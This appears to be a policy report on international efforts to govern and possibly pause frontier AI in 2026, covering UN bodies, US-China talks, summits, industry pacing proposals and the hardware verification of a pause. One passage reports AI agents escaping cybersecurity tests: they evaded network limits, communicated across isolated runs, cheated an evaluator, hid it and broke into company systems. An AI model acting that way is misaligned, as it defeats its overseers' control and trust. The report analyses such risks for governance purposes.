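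How far outsiders should trust that description is in dispute. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund built on technology wealth paid for the work, but that the panel disclosed neither the amounts nor any conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this shows that anyone has captured the panel. (Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed it.)

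Their objections to its methods are more serious. The panel is supposed to record scientific disagreements, but it mostly presents a consensus without explaining how it reached one. It warns that developers assess the safety of their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. It also gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophe than to harms that existing systems already cause, and does not explain why. A government that wanted to reject a pause could use any of these points to dismiss the findings used to support it.

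More government control would fix some of this but slow the AI panel down. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown later, but each assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel says its findings don't need UN approval, so it can work quickly, but the US government can also ignore it more easily.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a debate on AI. He presumably meant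 debates outside the General Assembly, which had already passed several resolutions on AI.

If coordination means bringing states together, the UN has done well, and no other forum on AI comes close to these numbers. But the UN describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body", and the meeting produced only a summary by its two chairs, mainly about the gap between rich and poor countries, help with infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children.

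Those themes reflect most members' desire for more AI. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the chairs, said that developing countries feared falling too far behind to ever catch up (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). McNeil argues that the UN encourages the spread of AI while warning about its risks, and so strengthens the companies whose power it criticises. A pause at the frontier need not conflict with the spread of AI, because poorer countries could keep adopting existing models and might even catch up a little. But they could also see a cap as a way for the leaders to keep their lead, as many saw the bargain on nuclear weapons, and their support would probably depend on getting something in return.

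Frontier companies were not very interested in the UN before September. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Oweke complained the companies kept asking governments to unite on AI safety but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it.

### September 2026

That changed after Amodei proposed that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and several other executives backed him. On 16 September Guterres told reporters that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". He wanted the countries at the frontier of AI to contact one another, exchange information and agree on common guardrails. When a reporter asked why he did not turn the following week's gathering of world leaders into a summit on the subject, he replied that there was no time to prepare one, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges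 AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident that summer. AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) had broken out of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. They got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

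Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. The panel accepted that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be.

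This is the UN's best work so far on establishing shared facts. The panel published within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. But it has no right to inspect anything, so it relied on what the two companies disclosed and on an investigation by METR. If a company kept an incident secret, the panel might never learn of it.

On the same day, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration calling for human control of frontier AI. It asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the declaration did not ask for a slowdown and that neither the United States nor China joined. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. The proposed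 institution could help trigger a pause, but nobody has started to negotiate one.

Guterres opened the Assembly's debate on 22 September by calling for the "responsible pacing" of AI development and a multilateral framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight. He compared the task to how rivals managed nuclear weapons in the Cold War, ITWeb reports. Trump said the same day that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and that the country was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Mearsheimer's argument about relative gains explains this refusal better than doubt about the science does, because a government that cares above all about its lead will not give it up when a UN panel describes the risks more clearly.

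On 23 September the Security Council heard from AI executives and Bengio before its own members spoke. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) report these positions:

| Speaker | Position |
|---|---|
| **United States** (Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser) | No global regulator; governments build their own expertise and share good practice |
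| **China** (Fu Cong, UN ambassador) | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders |
| **Britain** (Ed Miliband, foreign secretary) | Protecting the public is too important to leave to companies; AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency |
| **France** (Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister, in the chair) | An international framework to regulate AI |
| **Sam Altman**, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for warnings |
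| **Dario Amodei**, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; common tests; verification; incident reports |
| **Yoshua Bengio**, scientific panel | A shared definition of incidents and a system for reporting them; agreements that promote AI designed to be safe |

None of these proposals would have paused anything. Altman came closest when he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe, but he left it to the companies to hold back. He and Amodei both said they would slow down when they had to. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls for pacing.

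444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait, milyen veszélyeket rejtenek* (2026) reports that Kratsios opposed global rules on the grounds that nobody can effectively regulate a technology before fully understanding it. He has a point, since rules based on a poor measure of danger could stop harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. But the panel's evidence dilemma is a direct objection to his position. If understanding keeps falling behind the technology, his test will never be met, and waiting means choosing to let development continue. His argument is also weaker against a pause than against detailed regulation, because a pause would be meant to give people time to understand the technology.

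China may be no more open to a pause than the United States, although Fu's position sounds more favorable to one. He asked for regulation and emergency planning, not a limit on capabilities, and China has rejected calls to slow down. China also risked little by supporting international rules at the UN when the United States was certain to oppose them. Still, neither country rejected all cooperation, and the two governments discussed AI directly at the White House the next day.

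Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for a shared way of reporting incidents. That would be a modest achievement compared with a pause, but if a "warning shot" is supposed to trigger a pause, there has to be some agreed way of recognising a warning shot. Reporting would also require much less of companies than a cap, because a company can report an accident and carry on developing.

### The Bridgetown summit

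Guterres got a small summit on AI two months later, which he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. They called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres wants it to include safety tests, common standards, independent examination of advanced models, and reports of serious incidents across borders. He wants each country to have its own system rather than follow a single set of world rules, with the systems similar enough for one country to use another's test results. WAM (2026) also reports this approach from his opening speech.

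The call created no obligations. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in advance that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. The same article says the hosts did not plan to negotiate an outcome. Military AI was not on the agenda. The hosts hoped for about $3 billion to help poorer countries but named no donors. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were expected to attend, but there is no evidence that either government promised anything.

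Even the deadline was soft, since at his closing press conference Guterres asked states only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He added that the aim was not to stop innovation. He leaves office at the end of December and can only recommend the subject to his successor.

Mottley's more practical idea was that countries should buy AI only if it comes with a switch that lets them turn it off. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, likewise argued by video that companies should have to accept safety principles before selling in a market. Barbados is too small to impose such terms on OpenAI, but a large group of buyers might be able to. Parties to the Montreal Protocol used access to their markets to bring in countries that had stayed out. With AI, though, the buyers would be pressing the United States, which makes the best product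 and which many of them depend on for defence.

### How long it took

A new international body has to go through several political steps before its experts can start work. AI companies kept releasing models during each of them:

| Date | At the UN | At the companies |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2023** | Guterres appoints his advisers | OpenAI's best model is GPT-4 |
| **September 2024** | The advisers propose a scientific panel | OpenAI releases o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers |
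| **August 2025** | The Assembly creates the panel | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| **February 2026** | The Assembly appoints its members | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| **July 2026** | The panel publishes its preliminary report | Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are already out |
| **September 2026** | The panel publishes its first brief | OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new model within a week of calling for pacing |

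The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

About 21 months passed between the proposal for a panel and the panel's preliminary report. By the panel's figures, the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over 21 months, the tasks would become 8 times as long at the slower rate and about 38 times as long at the faster rate. If governments took this long to negotiate the details of a pause, companies would have replaced the systems covered by the limits long before the limits were set.

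However, governments took about 17 of those 21 months to set up the panel. They spent 11 agreeing to create it and nearly six more appointing its members, who then wrote the report in less than five. Once the panel existed, its brief on the OpenAI incident took about two months. Most of the delay therefore came from building the institution, which is a reason to build one before a crisis. The panel's speed gives little reason to expect a quick decision during a crisis, because governments would again have to agree.

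### Powerless, or a foundation?

In *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), Chatham House called the new bodies "mostly powerless" because they are short of money, have no means of enforcement, and face rivalry between the United States and China. Nighat Dad, who sat on the 2023 advisory body, said that the power to slow AI development lay with a few companies and the governments that host them.

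An event in June 2026 supports Dad's view. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of the world's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, and lifted the order 18 days later. The order did not stop the development of new models, but it took effect before the UN's panel had published anything. Tucker and colleagues consider it an example of reckless discretion, since officials imposed and reversed it without a process set out in law. It still shows that a state with authority over the companies can act within days. The UN has no such authority and can get it only if that state agrees.

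Defenders of the UN's work think it could become the basis for binding rules. The ozone talks went from shared research to binding cuts in two years. The climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Chatham House itself thinks the AI bodies could produce norms that matter without being binding, and praises them as the world's most inclusive forum on AI. If the United States and China ever agreed on a pause, they would need a definition of the danger that neither had written, and other countries would be more willing to join if they had taken part from the start.

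The climate example supports only part of this hope, because world emissions kept rising for decades after the convention. The ozone example is weak for a different reason. The United States wanted limits on CFCs, but it voted against the AI panel and has rejected global control of AI.

The United States proposed the UN's first AI resolution in 2024 but, after a change of president, voted against the UN's AI panel two years later. A later government or a bad enough accident could reverse American policy again, though Oweke expects little to change in the short run and calls winning Washington over "an extremely uphill task".

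UN members will review both bodies in 2027 or 2028. They could turn the Dialogue into a forum that negotiates texts, or start talks on a legal instrument. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* points out that they could also decide the bodies have failed and end the UN's work on AI.

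## Agreements on AI outside the United Nations

If the United States and China both wanted to pause AI, they could agree on terms between themselves and bring in other countries later. In the second half of 2026, the two governments began talking about the dangers of AI, and many of the people who build it asked for a way to slow down.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. The think tank Brookings describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

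The United States and China tried again at a higher level in September 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, negotiated for 12 hours in Manhattan a few days before their presidents met. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, Bessent wanted an "incident line" and shared protocols for the worst threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups.

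Trump and Xi approved the plan that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for "SI incidents", according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. "Super intelligence" here means AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and that on 29 September he ordered the executive branch to use the new term. China's foreign ministry described the same dialogue and channel in a one-page statement with little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

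Neither the United States nor China promised to limit anything. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share technology with a country he believed was at least a year behind.

The two governments have not said which incidents count or how serious one has to be. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. The July break-in at Hugging Face would count by Triolo's test but probably not by Chan's.

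Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise it might have nothing to pass on. Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Companies will also worry that an honest account of an accident may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with weapons inspections.

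Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government put that in writing. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, over Chinese objections.

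Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that September's results might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship would allow. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a university institute in Beijing, complain that China has not publicly set out what it wants from the dialogue, so the Americans propose much of the agenda.

### The hotline of 1963

Many people call the new channel a hotline, after the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador gave his telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle, and the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link.

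The partial test ban followed within seven weeks, but the hotline probably did little to bring it about. Talks on testing had been going on for nearly five years, and the same fright had hastened both agreements. The hotline limited no weapons, and the superpowers did not cap their missiles for another nine years. It was most useful for preventing misunderstandings. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack.

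An AI channel is harder to make work than the nuclear hotline was, because Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled their own missiles, whereas an AI accident will probably begin inside a company. AI accidents are also harder to define than nuclear ones, and the superpowers did not formally agree to report even those to each other until 1971. A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

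### Summits, and the plan for a Manchester Compact

Governments have also discussed AI at a series of summits, beginning in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. Hardly anything they or AI companies have agreed to is binding.

| Agreement | Who joined | Binding? | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Recognises a risk of catastrophic harm |
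| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | No | Each company sets its own danger thresholds and stops if it cannot stay below them |
| **Council of Europe convention, 2024** | Signatories include the US, Britain and the EU | Yes, once ratified | Protects human rights; mostly exempts research and national security |
| **Paris statement, 2025** | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | No | Calls for open, inclusive and ethical AI |
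| **White House Accord, 2026** | Six American companies | No | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by boards |

The EU's AI Act is also binding, and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, but it does not cap capabilities either.

The Seoul commitments come closest to a pause, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but each company judges its own compliance. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the July break-in may have crossed the "critical" level at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development until it had better controls, and that OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called September's White House Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

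Governments' interest in safety faded as the summits went on. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, describe a turn in 2025 towards innovation and competition. The organisers of the first meeting called it a safety summit, but the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was an "impact" summit.

Britain now wants to bring safety back through the G20, a group of the largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four principles, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

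- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a pause, although the first would be hard to honour without stopping some projects. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

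Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied at home, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) reports. The precedent is useful because many governments wrote the resulting bank rules, known as Basel III, into law and made their banks hold more capital, even though the rules were never a treaty. But banks were already failing when the G20 acted, and no government thought that weak banks would give it an advantage over its rivals.

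The compact would need American and Chinese approval. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that an official familiar with the British discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing". That would let other countries proceed if the United States refused, but it would leave out the laboratories that matter most.

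The G20 has done little on AI. It adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, and the United States did not attend the 2025 summit (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*). Turobov's *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (2025) examined 71 G20 documents and found no language of race or rivalry about AI, but diplomats can easily avoid such language while their governments compete. The Manchester summit is almost a year away, a long time at the current pace of AI.

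### The companies ask for brakes

In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, Scientific American reported. Its main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking, according to The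 Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must slow the race in order to survive.

Amodei's September essay turned this into a plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they could check that it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would seek whatever agreements with authoritarian governments they could verify. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

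Even Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would want a pause that included everybody. The question is fair, because the sceptics' argument concerns only whether a pause is feasible.

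Whether China has to take part depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead were that long, the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead. Even by his estimate, this would be difficult, since Chinese laboratories trail by months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. He would have the United States pause first to show Beijing that it was serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China kept racing.

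### Objections to an industry slowdown

Meta and Nvidia have resisted calls for restraint before. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause to the Catholic Church asking for a moratorium on the printing press. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, which it considered overreach. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, complained in 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Huang, who had a commercial interest in selling chips, argued that open development is safer. However, Meta's current chief scientist signed the July statement, and the heads of both companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for audits but not a slower pace.

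Other critics think a slowdown would benefit the companies proposing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would drive out newcomers who cannot afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when he proposed slowing down, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Both objections are good reasons for someone outside the industry to decide how fast AI development should go.

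American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pact between AI companies to delay better models could look very much like such an agreement. Lawyers are already advising laboratories on this risk, for example in Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Governments can remove this obstacle. In 2020 the American government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic without breaking antitrust rules. Congress could also order every company to slow down, without any pact between them.

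Meanwhile, the companies keep releasing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic followed its September release with two more frontier models on 9 November. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though nobody outside the company can check the original date. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Amodei can reply that he only ever promised pacing, but six weeks is a small sacrifice, and it suggests that even a worried company will give up little while its rivals continue.

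### Small groups or everyone?

The main argument for small groups is speed. Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel about two months after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, whereas the UN took 21 months to get from proposing a scientific panel to publishing its first report. However, the UN report was finished, while the channel was still only a promise. Two governments can also trade secrets and concessions that they would never discuss in front of 191 others. But a small group removes only the vetoes of countries that matter less. Trump's refusal to slow down blocks a pause in two-country talks as much as it does at the UN.

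Small groups can also compete with each other. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, which would give other countries a growing reason to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked similarly. China is building its own group. Xi has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, and in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, Asia Times reports. If each side recruits members mainly to beat the other, both groups could grow without bringing a pause any closer.

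The other weakness is that more countries can enter the field later. The United Arab Emirates has planned a data centre campus that would draw a gigawatt of power, and other countries will follow as chips get cheaper. A small group can delay them by controlling what they buy. Seven rich countries did this with missile technology in 1987, when they informally agreed to restrict exports. Their group now has 35 members. It helped to end an Argentine missile project but did not stop North Korea or Iran from developing missiles.

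Countries that had no say in a cap also have less reason to respect it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows one way to combine the two approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of the text between themselves and presented identical drafts in 1967. Other countries then insisted on additions, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968.

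## Whether a pause in AI development could be verified and sustained

However many governments agree to a pause, each will want proof that the others have stopped. AI software can be hard to track because people can copy it in seconds and run it almost anywhere, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientists who advise the Secretary-General, sets out the case for monitoring this hardware. Frontier AI cannot do without it, and large clusters of chips are easier to observe than data or algorithms.

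### What there is to count

Inspectors could count the chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity the data centres draw, and the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a training run. These quantities are connected. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a large training run gets half of that in practice, its size is

operations = chips × ½ × 10¹⁵ × seconds.

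Ten thousand H100 chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, somewhat less than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4. An inspector who knows how many chips a country has, and how long it has had them, can estimate the largest training run it could have carried out.

Unlike most software, AI development depends on chips that come from very few places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced ones. They think governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years because the supply chain is so narrow.

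One recommendation is to track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Such a search would be difficult because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which contain AI chips, and a missing chip looks much like other computer parts from a distance.

### Ways to check, and what they reveal

Verifying a pause requires knowing where AI chips are and what they are being used for. Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways to find this out, assuming that the violator might be a government willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection.

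| Check | When governments could use it | What the host must allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Register of chips, with inspections** | Within a year | Inspectors count the chips, and cameras watch them |
| **Chips that report their location** | In two years or more | Very little, since a chip may reveal only its general location |
| **Work records that inspectors partly re-run** | Probably years away | Code and data, under tight security |
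| **Slow connections between groups of chips** | Soon, with minor changes to equipment | Access to the building but not to the code |
| **Sealed processor beside each chip** | After up to two years of design and testing, plus time to install it | Brief access to the chips |
| **Tests of finished models** | Simple versions soon | A secure environment that protects both sides' secrets |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Soon, with no new technology | Access to staff |

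A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 km away. The check fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine could then reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand the most capable governments.

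A data centre could show how its chips were used by accounting for their time, much as nuclear plants account for their material. Suppose it runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm that 7 million of those went on permitted work, the remaining 200,000 are enough for only about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Inspectors could check the records by re-running a sample of the jobs. But re-running them exposes code and data, so both sides would need a data centre that neither suspected of leaking, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

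Limits on the connections between chips would reveal much less. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. For example, inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones to anything outside it. The group could still serve users but would be of little use in a large training run.

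Inspections are the checks governments could start soonest, but they are also among the most intrusive, so they run into Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which a state refuses inspectors who would learn too much. Better devices would reduce the access inspectors need, but are not ready. David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, a pause is possible without the missing technology, but more expensive.

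*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, describes a way to add checks to chips already in use. Its author concedes that both sides would first need to know where the chips are, but considers this more a political problem than a technical one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification, though they are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

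### Where verification is weakest

About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The other 1 per cent could still matter, because if the world had the equivalent of ten million H100 chips, 1 per cent would be 100,000, and together those could do 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. Scher and Thiergart think governments might be able to find a secret site with more than 50,000 chips but are less hopeful about smaller ones.

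Chips already sold are another gap in verification. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them, so governments would have to compile one from companies' declarations, sales records and intelligence. Monitoring chip factories would not solve this, because a secret project could use chips already sold if it had enough of them, even if they were a small share of the world's total.

More efficient training methods may be the hardest problem for a pause, since they weaken any limit on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today.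 A cap on operations alone would therefore slow AI development but not pause it.

### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. They wrote a full treaty text, which limits training as follows:

| Size of training run | Rule |
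|---|---|
| **Below 10²² operations** | No approval or monitoring |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ operations** | Developers need approval, accept monitoring and use only listed methods |
| **Above 10²⁴ operations** | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not give them more than 10²³ operations of further training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train a similar model the same way under these limits.

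Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need about four years to do 10²⁴ operations, so a small unregistered cluster would make slow progress. But if methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, about five chips could do the work of those 16 after one year, and less than one chip could after three, so governments would end up trying to monitor home computers.

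The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of the design, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and a government that wanted to cheat could employ some of those people in secret.

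The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto, and would invite other powerful states to join later. A technical body would check compliance. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days, which would give the treaty some of the flexibility that helped the Montreal Protocol.

For a pause to last, every country would eventually have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Countries in the agreement would deny chips and chip-making equipment to those that stayed out. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence, they would first use diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the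 project by other means.

The treaty might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that it would work technically if governments adopted it straight away, but that better methods could undermine it later. They wrote that the political will did not exist, because neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough. They suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the harder restrictions in stages.

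### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group published a more permissive design in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a deal that begins with the United States and China, as a detailed story about the years to 2040. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises its stages:

1. In 2029 the two countries halt the development of new models but keep using existing ones.
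2. By 2030 most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development.
3. Until 2035 AI becomes gradually more capable, up to the level of the best human experts.
4. From 2035 to 2039 the consortium holds it there, while researchers learn to train honest AI and confirm that it is safe.
5. From 2040 the consortium relaxes the cap if the safety work has succeeded.

The plan has two pauses with a slowdown between them. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers", and in the story the economy is growing about 100 per cent a year by 2035.

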